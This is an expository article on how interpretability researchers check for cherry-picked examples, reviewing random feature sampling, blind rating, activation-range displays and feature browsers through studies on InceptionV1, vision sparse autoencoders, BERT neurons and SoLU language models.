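# Random sampling, blind rating and other checks on selected examples in AI interpretability research

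## Selected examples and the practices meant to correct them

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks, the systems behind image recognition and chatbots. Training sets a network's internal numbers automatically, and nobody writes down what each part is for, so researchers infer a part's role largely from the inputs that make it respond. They often publish the result as a small gallery showing a part of the network, a label such as "dog head", and a row of images or text snippets that make the part respond. A large network has so many parts that a gallery of clear cases is easy to fill, whatever the rest look like. To show how typical the displayed cases are, some researchers draw parts at random, rate them blind, show weak responses alongside strong ones, or put the whole collection online publicly.

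### Units, features and top examples

A unit is one built-in component of a network, such as a neuron. For each input, it produces a number called its activation, which is higher the more strongly the unit responds. Image networks also have channels, which apply the same detector at every position in the picture, and researchers commonly treat a whole channel as one unit. A language model reads its input as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each unit has an activation at every token.

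To guess what a unit responds to, a researcher runs a large dataset through the network and picks out the inputs that activate the unit most, called its top examples. If the top twenty images all contain curved lines, the obvious guess is that the unit detects curves. In a related technique, feature visualization, a program adjusts an artificial image step by step, without using a dataset, until the unit responds as strongly as possible.

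Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over several neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cautions that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models and that polysemantic units can arise without it.

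If a network does spread its concepts over many neurons, the thing to look for is a direction, meaning a particular mixture of neuron activations. Such a direction is a feature. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues, lightly simplified,

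$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of neuron activations for one input, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is that feature's activation, which is zero for most features on any given input. Their main dictionary has 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. Features have top examples just as units do, and the problem of selection is the same for both.

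This procedure does not guarantee that a person can make sense of a feature. Barez and colleagues define a feature strictly, as a structure whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. But researchers usually call every dictionary entry a feature, whether or not it has been tested, so it makes sense to ask what share of features is interpretable.

### Two kinds of selection

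An author who illustrates a network with examples chooses which features to show and which inputs to show for each feature. Either choice can make the network look more orderly than it is.

Kriegeskorte (2015), in a review of deep networks as models of vision, raised two problems with a figure that showed 20 units, four from each of five layers, each with a fragment of an image that had strongly activated it. First, one image template cannot describe a unit that sits behind several nonlinear steps, so a reader would need to see many of the images that activate it. Second, the 20 units were selected because they fitted a theoretical bias towards interpretable units, which "may be the exception rather than the rule". It was also unclear whether the network needed these units, since the essential information could lie in weak activity across many units. Five years later, Borowski, Zimmermann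 and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, cited this concern about selection and compared hand-picked units with random ones.

Top examples can mislead because they show only a unit's strongest responses. If a unit's hundred strongest responses were all to cats and its next ten thousand mostly to cars, its top examples would show only cats. According to Bricken and colleagues, many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to one thing until someone inspects their weaker activations. Borowski and colleagues note the criticism that synthetic images, too, may never show a pattern that draws, say, 70% of the maximal activation. Synthetic images can also look nothing like the inputs a neuron responds to. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, retell Huszár's example of a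 neuron that responds to pictures of random static, for which the "optimal" image may be a plain gray square.

A paper can correct the selection of features without correcting the selection of examples, or the reverse. If it draws features at random but prints only their top examples, readers still see every feature at its best. If it documents one striking feature at every level of activation, readers learn a great deal about that feature but nothing about the others in the dictionary.

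### Four practices

**Random feature samples** address the choice of features. Every eligible feature has the same chance of appearing, so the share of interpretable features in the sample estimates their share among all eligible features. That share depends on whether dead features, which never activate on a large sample of data, count as eligible. Barez and colleagues report that dead features can make up 10–50% of a poorly tuned dictionary. Excluding them is reasonable because they have no activations to examine, but the estimate then covers only the live features. If 80% of the live features are interpretable and 30% of the dictionary is dead, 56% of the whole dictionary is interpretable.

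A sample of features also comes from only one training run. When researchers retrain the same autoencoder from a different random starting point, often fewer than half of the features recur, according to the same survey, and those that recur tend to be frequent and clear in meaning. Showing only clear features therefore probably makes the dictionary look both more interpretable and more stable than it is.

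**Blind rating** reduces bias in how features are judged, but doesn't change how the features or examples were selected. People or language models score features without knowing which method or condition each one comes from, such as whether it is a neuron or an SAE feature. A researcher who hopes a new method works may see patterns that others would not; Leavitt and Morcos compare inspecting visualizations to a Rorschach test. Blinding makes raters equally generous to both conditions, but they may still be too generous. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), another survey, warns that a description inferred from top examples can reflect regularities in those examples even when the direction behind them is random. The difference between two blind scores is therefore more trustworthy than either score alone.

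**Showing the activation range** addresses the choice of inputs by dividing the span from a feature's weakest to its strongest activation into intervals and showing examples from each. A purely random sample would show little of this range, because a sparse feature is at zero on nearly all inputs. Olah and colleagues report that images that strongly activate InceptionV1's curve detectors reliably contain curves in the expected orientation, while images that activate them moderately tend to contain less perfect curves or curves at a slightly wrong angle. These weaker responses support the label because they are still to curves. Weaker responses to something unrelated, such as cars for a unit labelled a cat detector, would undermine it.

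Examples from across a feature's activation range help researchers assess specificity, which is how reliably the named concept is present when the feature is active. They can't establish sensitivity, or how reliably the feature activates when the concept is present, because they leave out cases where the concept appears and the feature stays inactive. To find those cases, a researcher has to collect instances of the concept and check whether the feature responds. For example, Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that may stay at zero on the token "short" because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead.

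**Public feature browsers** are websites that let readers choose which features to examine, with examples and statistics for all or a large share of the features in a dictionary. They can address the selection of features, and also the selection of inputs if their pages include weak activations. The browser that Bricken and colleagues published has a "random" sort order, so visitors can draw an unbiased sample. But visitors have to draw and judge the sample themselves, and those who look up only the features a paper highlighted will see the paper's own selection.

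### What a gallery and a sample can establish

If only 5% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 are interpretable, there are still about 205 interpretable features, enough to fill ten galleries of twenty selected examples with no repeats. A gallery of twenty might look just the same if 95% were interpretable. Its quality is therefore evidence of how hard the author searched, but almost no evidence of the share of features that are interpretable. A random draw of 30 features from the 5% dictionary would contain 1.5 interpretable features on average, and about one such draw in five would contain none.

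Now suppose that a researcher draws 30 features at random from some other dictionary and finds 24 of them interpretable. The best estimate of the share is 80%, but 30 is a small number. The Wilson interval, a standard way to put a margin of error on a proportion, is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With an observed share $\hat{p} = 0.8$, a sample size $n = 30$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%. A sample of thirty features is therefore enough to rule out a dictionary in which only 5% of features are interpretable, but too small to distinguish one in which a third are obscure from one in which a tenth are. If 96 out of 120 features were interpretable, the interval would narrow to about 72–86%, so halving the uncertainty requires rating about four times as many features.

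The interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the judge was lenient or saw only top examples, the true share may lie well outside the interval, and a larger sample would narrow the interval without correcting the bias.

### Falsifiability and existence proofs

Leavitt and Morcos, then at Facebook AI Research, objected to more than unrepresentative pictures. They argued that interpretability researchers too rarely state hypotheses that evidence could contradict. One example they give of a weak hypothesis is that if selectivity for particular features is important to a network, then we should find selective neurons. This is testable, but finding such neurons would mean little, because the hypothesis gives no baseline for how many would turn up by chance, and they might exist even if the network didn't need them. A stronger version predicts that disabling the neurons selective for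 curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are.

A gallery of selected examples shows little more than that some features are interpretable, and a search through a dictionary of thousands would very likely find some. A random sample can test the stronger claim that most features in the dictionary are interpretable. Leavitt and Morcos recommend showing where an example lies in the distribution it came from. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) revisits their argument and concludes that causal methods, which intervene on a network and observe the effect, come closer to the standard of falsifiability. It adds that these methods still face structural limits, since a properly falsifiable claim needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects and clear criteria for success.

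Selected examples are nonetheless good evidence for some claims. One sound case is enough to prove that a thing exists, however many uninteresting cases the author passed over. Olah and Jermyn give the fullest defence of this view in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They argue that Robert Hooke's seventeenth-century drawing of cells under a microscope showed something real, even if he had looked at hundreds of dull things and left them out. They also distrust summary statistics in such a young field. When their own group worked on one variant of dictionary training, the statistics looked promising, but the researchers then inspected the features and found that the statistics were misleading.

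Their defence holds only if the structure in the example did not come from somewhere else. They mention saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, and which can look richly structured simply because the image is. The same objection applies to top examples, because text has its own structure, and ranking many sentences, even along a random direction, can put similar ones together. A row of matching snippets is therefore weaker evidence than Hooke's cells. The evidence is much stronger when the researcher also alters the feature and the model's output changes as expected from the label.

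In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and suppressing them or injecting others changed the probabilities of the final word. One poem is enough to show that the model can plan towards a rhyme, but not how often it does. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their case studies as both existence proofs and a biased sample.

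Selected examples become a problem when evidence that something exists is treated as evidence that it is common. Olah and colleagues give seven separate lines of evidence for curve detectors, but for the much broader claim that the typical neuron, or other direction, is understandable, they cite thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons. They label their general claims speculative, and their long experience is some evidence, but a reader cannot check it. Bricken and colleagues called their own detailed examples cherry-picked and separately asked how interpretable the remaining features were.

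## Hand-picked and random units compared in image networks

Readers can't check an impression that a researcher has formed through long experience with neurons, but an experiment can test whether it also holds for units that nobody selected. Borowski and colleagues ran this kind of test on InceptionV1, the network used in many of the best-known galleries. They asked people to predict what a unit would respond to, rather than to judge whether it looked interpretable, and they included both random units and units chosen for being especially clear.

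### A prediction task instead of a rating

In each trial, a participant saw two groups of nine reference images for one unit (here a channel, averaged over all positions in the image). One group activated the unit very strongly and the other very weakly. The participant then had to pick which of two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, activated it strongly. The reference images were either photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, or synthetic images made by feature visualization. Participants had unlimited time and learned the right answer after every trial.

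The network itself supplies the right answer, which is the main advantage over ratings of the kind that people have given to language-model features. A generous rater can call every unit interpretable, but generosity doesn't help anyone predict. Guessing does help, so the raw percentages look better than they are. If participants know the answer on a share $k$ of trials and guess on the rest, their accuracy $a$ is

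$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = 2a - 1$$

and an accuracy of 82% corresponds to knowing the answer 64% of the time.

Experiment I used 45 units and 10 participants, all familiar with this type of network. Experiment II used 80 units and 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and varied how many reference images people saw. The margins in the table are two standard errors, and chance is 50%.

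| Experiment and reference images | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment I, nine strong and nine weak | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Experiment II, nine strong and nine weak | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Experiment II, one strong only | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

The researchers had included the photographs as a simple baseline, but participants did better with them than with the synthetic images. Participants in Experiment I were also more confident with the photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster. With no reference images, they performed close to chance. Laypeople and experts did equally well in Experiment II. The last row matters for published galleries, which often show a single image per unit. By the formula above, people shown one synthetic image knew the answer on only about 28% of trials.

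The same participants also rated, on a scale from −100 to 100, how intuitive they found synthetic images as an explanation of the photographs that activate a unit. The average rating was neutral and individual ratings varied widely, even though all three units rated came from a published gallery of hand-picked units. People can evidently use images they don't find intuitive, so a unit may rank differently by rating than by a prediction task.

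### How much difference hand-picking made

Experiment I directly tested the effect of hand-picking units. The researchers drew 36 of its 45 units at random, one from each of the four branches in each of the network's nine main modules. The other nine were hand-picked. Seven came from the gallery in *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article by Chris Olah and two co-authors, and the researchers chose the other two for layers where the gallery had no suitable unit. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not significant with either synthetic images (p = .18) or photographs (p = .59), meaning that chance alone could easily produce gaps of this size. When the researchers combined the two kinds of reference image, the difference was significant (p = .035). They concluded that any effect of hand-picking is small.

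This is good evidence that the high scores did not come from hand-picking. The hand-picked units made up a fifth of the trials. Even if participants had answered all of those correctly, an overall accuracy of 82% would mean at least 77% on the random units. With photographs, the same calculation gives at least 90%.

The evidence that hand-picking makes no difference is much weaker. Ten people judged nine hand-picked units, giving only 90 answers for each kind of reference image. Even if those answers were independent, the gap between hand-picked and random units would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The significance test compares averages across people, so its result applies to other people judging the same nine units, but not to other hand-picked units. All nine came from the same branch of the network, whereas the random units came from all four, so a difference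 between branches could hide an effect of hand-picking or be mistaken for one. With photographs, participants did so well on the random units that scores on the hand-picked units could be at most ten points higher.

With the same arrangement of synthetic images, accuracy was ten points lower in Experiment II, which used only random units, than in Experiment I. The absence of hand-picked units cannot explain the whole drop. If participants in Experiment I had also scored 72% on random units, they would have needed an impossible 122% on the hand-picked ones to average 82%. The two experiments also differed in their participants, layers and particular units, and some mixture of these differences probably shifted accuracy by more than the effect the selection test was meant to detect.

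The test photographs limit the result further, because they all came from the extremes. The researchers ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs by how strongly they activated each unit. The strongly activating test photograph always ranked between 91st and 110th, and the weakly activating one was among the bottom 20. Participants were therefore matching top examples to other top examples. A unit that responds most strongly to cats and less strongly to cars could earn a perfect score, because no car would appear. Although the experiment included randomly chosen units, it still used inputs selected for extreme activation, as a gallery does. Borowski and colleagues deliberately used extreme test photographs to find an upper bound on how much the images could help participants, and they proposed testing less extreme photographs next.

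Participants could also choose correctly without a correct idea of what the unit responds to. A few explained that when they could identify the weakly activating photograph, they chose the other one. The researchers looked through individual units afterwards and were often surprised that people had found the right answer. The easy units seemed to respond to clear object parts or shapes, while the difficult ones tended to have very varied reference images or to match no familiar concept.

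### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Advocates of synthetic images have argued that these images isolate what causes a unit to respond. A photograph of a dog contains both eyes and a face, so it cannot show which one the unit responds to, whereas an optimized image might contain only eyes. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this argument with a harder prediction task. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more.

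The team sampled units at random from nine layers and two branches of InceptionV1, and recruited 323 people online. Each person saw only one kind of reference image. Accuracy was 68% with synthetic images and 60% with no reference images. Photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch all gave 66–67%. After correction for guessing, the share of trials on which people knew the answer rose from about 20% with no reference images to 36% with synthetic images. Inattention probably doesn't explain the low scores, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the online participants.

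Much of that accuracy required no knowledge of the unit. Two simple rules each scored 63%: always choosing the copy whose main object was least covered, and always choosing the copy whose patch hid the less varied region. A unit's reference images therefore added about five percentage points to what a person could score with common sense about photographs.

Hand-picking may matter more in this task than in the earlier one. Participants scored close to chance or just above it on most of the random units, but a few units were easy. A gallery drawn from those few would give a very misleading picture of the rest. Zimmermann and colleagues also used hand-picked trials that they considered obvious to catch inattentive participants, and excluded people who missed too many. Because they chose these trials to be easy, comparing them with the random units does not fairly measure selection bias. The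 comparison does show that an author could readily find convincing cases in a network where most cases are hard.

### More models and less extreme test images

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) applied the original task to nine networks. These ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to a network with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The researchers drew 84 units from each network, choosing a layer at random and then a unit within it, because later layers usually contain more units and would otherwise dominate the sample. A unit in a small layer therefore had a better chance of selection than one in a large layer, so the averages describe a typical layer better than a typical unit.

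They also calculated in advance how many units they needed. They considered a difference of ten percentage points between two networks large enough to matter in practice, and scores in their pilot study had a standard deviation of about 15 points. With strict limits on statistical error, detecting such a difference required 86 units per network. They settled on 84 so that 63 participants judging 40 units each would give exactly 30 answers per unit. By that standard, the nine hand-picked units in the 2020 experiment were far too few to detect a ten-point difference.

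The study collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from over 1,900 people, and 76,000 responses passed its quality checks. With test images from the extremes, accuracy with photographs was about 80% for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, though individual units within the same network differed considerably. Photographs again helped more than synthetic images wherever the researchers tested both, so the main finding of Borowski and colleagues holds for much larger random samples and for other networks.

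The researchers then made the test images less extreme for two of the networks. They kept the same reference images but took the test photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99 out of every 100 images. Even so, accuracy at that percentile dropped steeply when the reference images were photographs, and nearly to chance when they were synthetic. With photographs as references, it fell further at the lower percentiles. Top examples therefore help people recognize other top examples, but they are a poor guide to the unit's behavior at slightly lower activations.

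The harder task would arguably be unfair if a unit had one cluster of very strong responses and a separate cluster of moderate ones, because references from the first would be useless for the second. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the distribution of activations and found no such gap, only a single peak that tapered off smoothly. The subject of the images could still change along the way. A unit might respond most strongly to cats and a little less strongly to cars. People would then fail the task because the label "cat detector" is wrong for most of the unit's activation range, and a test of interpretability should reveal that.

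In the harder task, units that people found easy at the extremes did not necessarily remain easy on less extreme test images. An author who picks units because their top examples look clear is therefore partly selecting for clarity that disappears with less extreme images. The small difference between hand-picked and random units in 2020 came from a task that could not detect this. None of these studies compared the two groups on less extreme images, so the size of the selection effect there is unknown.

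### The objection that the test images were curated

A theoretical argument leads to a similar worry. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, treat a unit as a function $f$ that assigns an activation to every possible image. A perfect feature visualization would reveal the images at which $f$ reaches its maximum and minimum, along with the two values. Suppose someone uses that information to guess the activation for all other images. Guessing the midpoint every time keeps the error to at most half the range. The paper proves that no cleverer rule can guarantee anything better. For any rule that turns the extremes into a guess $g$, and for any unit, there is a function $f'$ with the same extremes for which

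$$\max_x |f'(x) - g(x)| \;\ge\; \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

The proof compares two functions along a line of images running from the lowest activation to the highest. One stays at the minimum until halfway and then climbs, while the other climbs at once and reaches the maximum by halfway. Both have the same extremes, but a guess at the halfway image's activation that is close for one must be far off for the other. The same construction shows that knowing the extremes cannot guarantee a correct answer even to whether a given image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The argument extends to photographs used as top examples.

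This seems to conflict with the experiments, in which people did much better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2020 experiment, reply that Borowski and colleagues set an easier task, because their participants judged "two curated samples", one with extremely high and one with extremely low activation, instead of random test images. They add that a person's guesses may happen to suit a particular unit, but that the person cannot know this in advance.

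The objection is right about what the 2020 accuracies measure, and the drop in accuracy in the 2023 study shows that it matters in practice. The proof is less damaging than it sounds because it concerns the worst case over all functions of a given kind, and training may produce well-behaved units far more often than misleading ones. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether it does. The 2023 results suggest an answer somewhere in between, at least for photographs, since accuracy fell sharply but not to chance at the first step.

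The same paper also offers a possible reason why synthetic images helped less than photographs. It compared the activity that the two kinds of image produce inside InceptionV1. Through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, a synthetic image for a class such as "cat" produced activity about as different from that of real cat photographs as photographs of other things did. An image can therefore activate a unit very strongly without being processed in the way ordinary photographs are.

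### Sparse autoencoder features in vision models

By 2026 researchers were applying SAEs to vision models, and questions about selection had shifted from units to features. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical problem with the usual way of collecting examples, which is to keep the images above some activation threshold. It shows that when strong activations are rare, most of the images that pass lie only just above the threshold. A slight change in the threshold can then replace many of the examples and make the feature appear to mean something else. This problem complements the complaint about extremes, which is that a handful of top images represents only the peak of a feature's activation range.

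Their alternative gives every natural image some weight, and more weight the more it activates the feature. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a natural image $x$ and $s(x)$ is the feature's activation on it, they draw examples from

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one and $\beta$ sets how strongly the sample favours high activations. At $\beta = 0$, the examples are ordinary natural images. In a simulation on artificial two-dimensional data, the authors matched this rule and a threshold to the same average activation. At the highest level they tried, the weighted examples stayed closer to the original distribution, at a distance of 0.51 against 0.62, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. For real features, they use an image generator guided by the feature's activation. The examples are thus synthetic again, and they are useful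 only if the generator's idea of a natural image is a good one.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, September 2026) adapted the automated interpretability score from text to images and included a small test with people. A program cuts each image into 16 patches, and a model describes each patch in words. A language model reads the descriptions for five strongly activating images, together with the activations, and proposes a concept. It then predicts the activation of every patch in ten further images, five of them strongly activating and five random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Because half of the test images are random, this is a broader test than choosing between two extremes, though it still leaves out most moderate activations.

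To test whether the scores reflect human understanding, the researchers gave 21 people a simplified version of the same task. It covered two features, one for tree branches and one for water, both chosen from the most active in the dictionary. People's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.51 and 0.63 on average, and the language model's at 0.66 and 0.88. Across 14 test images, the human and automated scores correlated at 0.62, but with so few images the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

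Two features selected for high activity cannot show how well people would do with a typical one. The researchers may also have raised the human scores by dropping participants whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know", which left 16 people. Some of those dropped may not have been trying, but people who found the features uninterpretable would be expected to give the same kinds of answers.

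Selection affects the automated results too. For the main comparison, Chiaburu and colleagues removed features that rarely fired, then scored only the 200 with the highest average activation, out of 12,288 in each dictionary. The average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and dataset, but they describe fewer than 2% of the features in each dictionary. The study's main conclusion is that these scores do not correlate strongly with other common measures of SAE quality, including one designed to detect whether a feature responds to a single concept. Researchers who use different measures to choose the best features could therefore display different examples.

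## Blind ratings of the strongest examples in BERT and SoLU models

Researchers who study language models have often used a quicker test than the prediction tasks for image networks. They read a unit's top examples and judge whether the examples have something in common. Two such studies drew neurons at random and hid the source of each set of examples from the raters, to guard against cherry-picked neurons and raters seeing patterns they hoped to find. Their main results were still misleading, largely because the raters saw only the strongest activations.

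### One neuron in three collections of text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a Google language model that converts a sentence into a list of 768 numbers called an embedding. They treated each position in the list as a neuron and the number there as that neuron's activation.

The researchers first ranked 164,246 questions from Quora by how strongly they activated neuron 221. Three of the top questions asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Someone who saw only these results would probably have labelled the neuron a detector of questions about songs. The researchers then ran the same model on 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia. The top examples included sentences about a football club's talks over a new stadium, an air battle in 1940 and a newsletter about the band Queen, each beginning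 with a date. In a sample of 198,085 sentences from novels, the top examples described characters pulling out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie.

Each of these sets of examples would be convincing alone, but they contradict one another. Bolukbasi and colleagues write that many other neurons behave like neuron 221. Because neuron 221 is itself a selected example, they also ran a blind test on a random sample.

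### Random neurons, random directions and random sentences

The test had three conditions. In one, annotators saw the ten top examples of a randomly chosen neuron. In another, they saw the top examples of a random direction, meaning an arbitrary mixture of all 768 neurons. If $x$ is a sentence's embedding and $v$ is the direction, the activation is

$$a_v(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{768} x_j v_j$$

A single neuron is the special case where $v$ is 1 at one position and 0 elsewhere. In the remaining condition, the annotators saw ten sentences drawn at random from a dataset.

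Two annotators from the research team judged each set of ten sentences. They knew which dataset the sentences came from but not which condition. They looked for any property that at least three of the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | Split | Average number of sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
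| Top examples of a random neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) | 6.80 |
| Top examples of a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) | 5.05 |

The random sentences show how often annotators find a pattern in text that wasn't selected by a neuron's activation. The gap between 14% and 80% is too wide to be chance, even in samples this small, since the 95% Wilson intervals run from about 5% to 31% and from 61% to 91%. If the researchers had stopped here, they could have reported that most BERT neurons are interpretable and cited a random sample, blind ratings and a control as support.

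The random directions undercut that conclusion. Nobody had reason to think that BERT used these particular mixtures, yet their top examples contained patterns as often as the neurons' top examples did, and the patterns covered as many sentences. The samples are too small to exclude a difference of up to about 20 percentage points. Even so, a pattern in the top examples is poor evidence that a neuron is a meaningful part of the model, because an arbitrary direction would probably produce one too.

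The 14% also depends on requiring both annotators to find a pattern. At least one of them found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets, and annotators found one in a third of all their individual judgements of random sets. A study with one annotator per set would have had a much higher baseline.

To measure how much interpretations changed between datasets, the researchers merged patterns with the same meaning and counted the distinct ones for each neuron. They found an average of 2.5 per neuron, whereas a neuron with a single stable meaning would have 1. Some of the extra patterns may have come from within a single dataset, since its examples can show several patterns and two people can describe the same examples differently.

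The number of neurons used to calculate the 80% is also not quite clear. The counts for the separate datasets add up to 25, which suggests that each entry is one neuron in one dataset. If some neurons appear more than once, as a comparison across datasets requires, the study sampled fewer than 25 different neurons.

Both annotators found a pattern in only 5 of the 12 sets of top examples from novels, compared with 42 of the 46 sets from the other three datasets (the Quora questions, the Wikipedia sentences and a larger random sample of Wikipedia). These counts include both neurons and random directions. The share of interpretable neurons therefore depends on the text as well as the model.

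### Why the patterns appeared

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes, one of which is that each dataset covers a narrow range of English. A simple classifier given only the embeddings could identify with high accuracy which of the four datasets a sentence came from. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region of the embedding space in each dataset.

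A neuron's top examples from different datasets often differ in activation level as well. When the researchers compared a neuron's top ten activations in one dataset with its top ten in another, the two ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every top example from one dataset activated the neuron more than every top example from the other. The top activations in the lower dataset would count as only moderate in the higher one, so switching datasets has some of the same effect as looking further down the activation range.

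A second cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together. If the embeddings form many clumps, each about one topic, the points furthest out in any direction will often include several from the same clump. These will share a topic even if that topic does not become steadily more common along that direction. This would explain why random directions did as well as neurons.

To test the idea, the researchers compared how close the top examples were to one another with how close each was to its nearest neighbours in the dataset. The overlap between the two sets of distances, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not (p = .0004). The researchers conclude that the patterns arise primarily from local similarity. That seems too strong, since both scores are close to zero, but local similarity does appear to contribute.

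Unusual sentences made the problem worse. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons, and the most isolated 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of all the top-ten places. Two randomly drawn neurons can therefore share top examples, in which case a random sample of neurons provides less independent evidence than its size suggests. The illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most isolated 10% of sentences, so outliers do not fully explain it.

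The remaining cause is differences among the six annotators. They each found between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction.

The patterns may change between datasets because a single neuron responds to several features. Neel Nanda, in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* (2024), argues that BERT's features are probably directions that do not line up with single neurons. If so, a neuron's top examples show whichever of the dataset's common features lines up best with it, and different datasets have different common features. Neuron 221 may then really respond both to questions about songs and to sentences that begin with dates, and each gallery shows part of what it responds to. If local similarity is to blame instead, a gallery may show only which cluster of sentences happened to lie furthest out in the neuron's direction. The blind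 test cannot distinguish these explanations, because both predict clear patterns within a dataset and different patterns across datasets.

Another analysis in the BERT paper, covering the whole activation range, gives some support to the charitable reading. The researchers sorted each dataset by a neuron's activation, cut it into fifths, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. In the Quora questions, for instance, "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 rose. If the five frequencies fell in random order, a steady trend would appear in 1.7% of cases (2 of the 120 possible orders). Within a single dataset, between 23% and 30% of the pairs of neurons and words showed one. Only 1.9% did so in all four datasets, which is still far more than chance would produce if the datasets were independent. Some neurons therefore track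 something general, but fewer than one in ten of the trends found in one dataset held in all four.

### Rating neurons in SoLU models

A year later, researchers at Anthropic used blind ratings to compare two kinds of model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted to build language models whose neurons would be easier to understand, and they changed the models' activation function, the formula that converts the inputs of a layer's neurons into activations. Their new function, SoLU, is

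$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

which makes the neurons in a layer compete, so that those with the largest inputs suppress the others and the model has a reason to give a concept its own neuron.

The researchers trained SoLU models and ordinary models in five sizes, from one layer to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. They drew 60 random neurons from each of these ten models and from an extra control model, 660 in all. The raters, who were among the paper's authors, did not know which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they typically saw 20 snippets of text, each a few paragraphs long, with stronger activations in deeper red. They marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or phrases about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. Each decision took one to two minutes.

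Elhage and colleagues knew of the BERT study and its warning about top examples. They chose a quick test because a thorough one was impractical for hundreds of neurons. An earlier team, for example, had written two papers on a handful of curve detectors. At one to two minutes per neuron, going through 660 neurons once takes 11 to 22 hours.

In the models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. With 240 neurons of each kind, this 25-point gain has a margin of error of about nine points, assuming the ratings are independent. In the 64-layer models, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, or from 20 to 25 of 60 neurons. That gain has a margin of error of about 17 points, so it is compatible with no effect and, just barely, with the same effect as in the smaller models. The paper describes a sharp drop in the benefit at this size, but 60 neurons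 per model are too few to establish one.

The authors suggest that larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater is less likely to recognize in two minutes. If that were the whole explanation, the ordinary 64-layer model should also have scored lower than smaller ordinary models, but it scored about the same.

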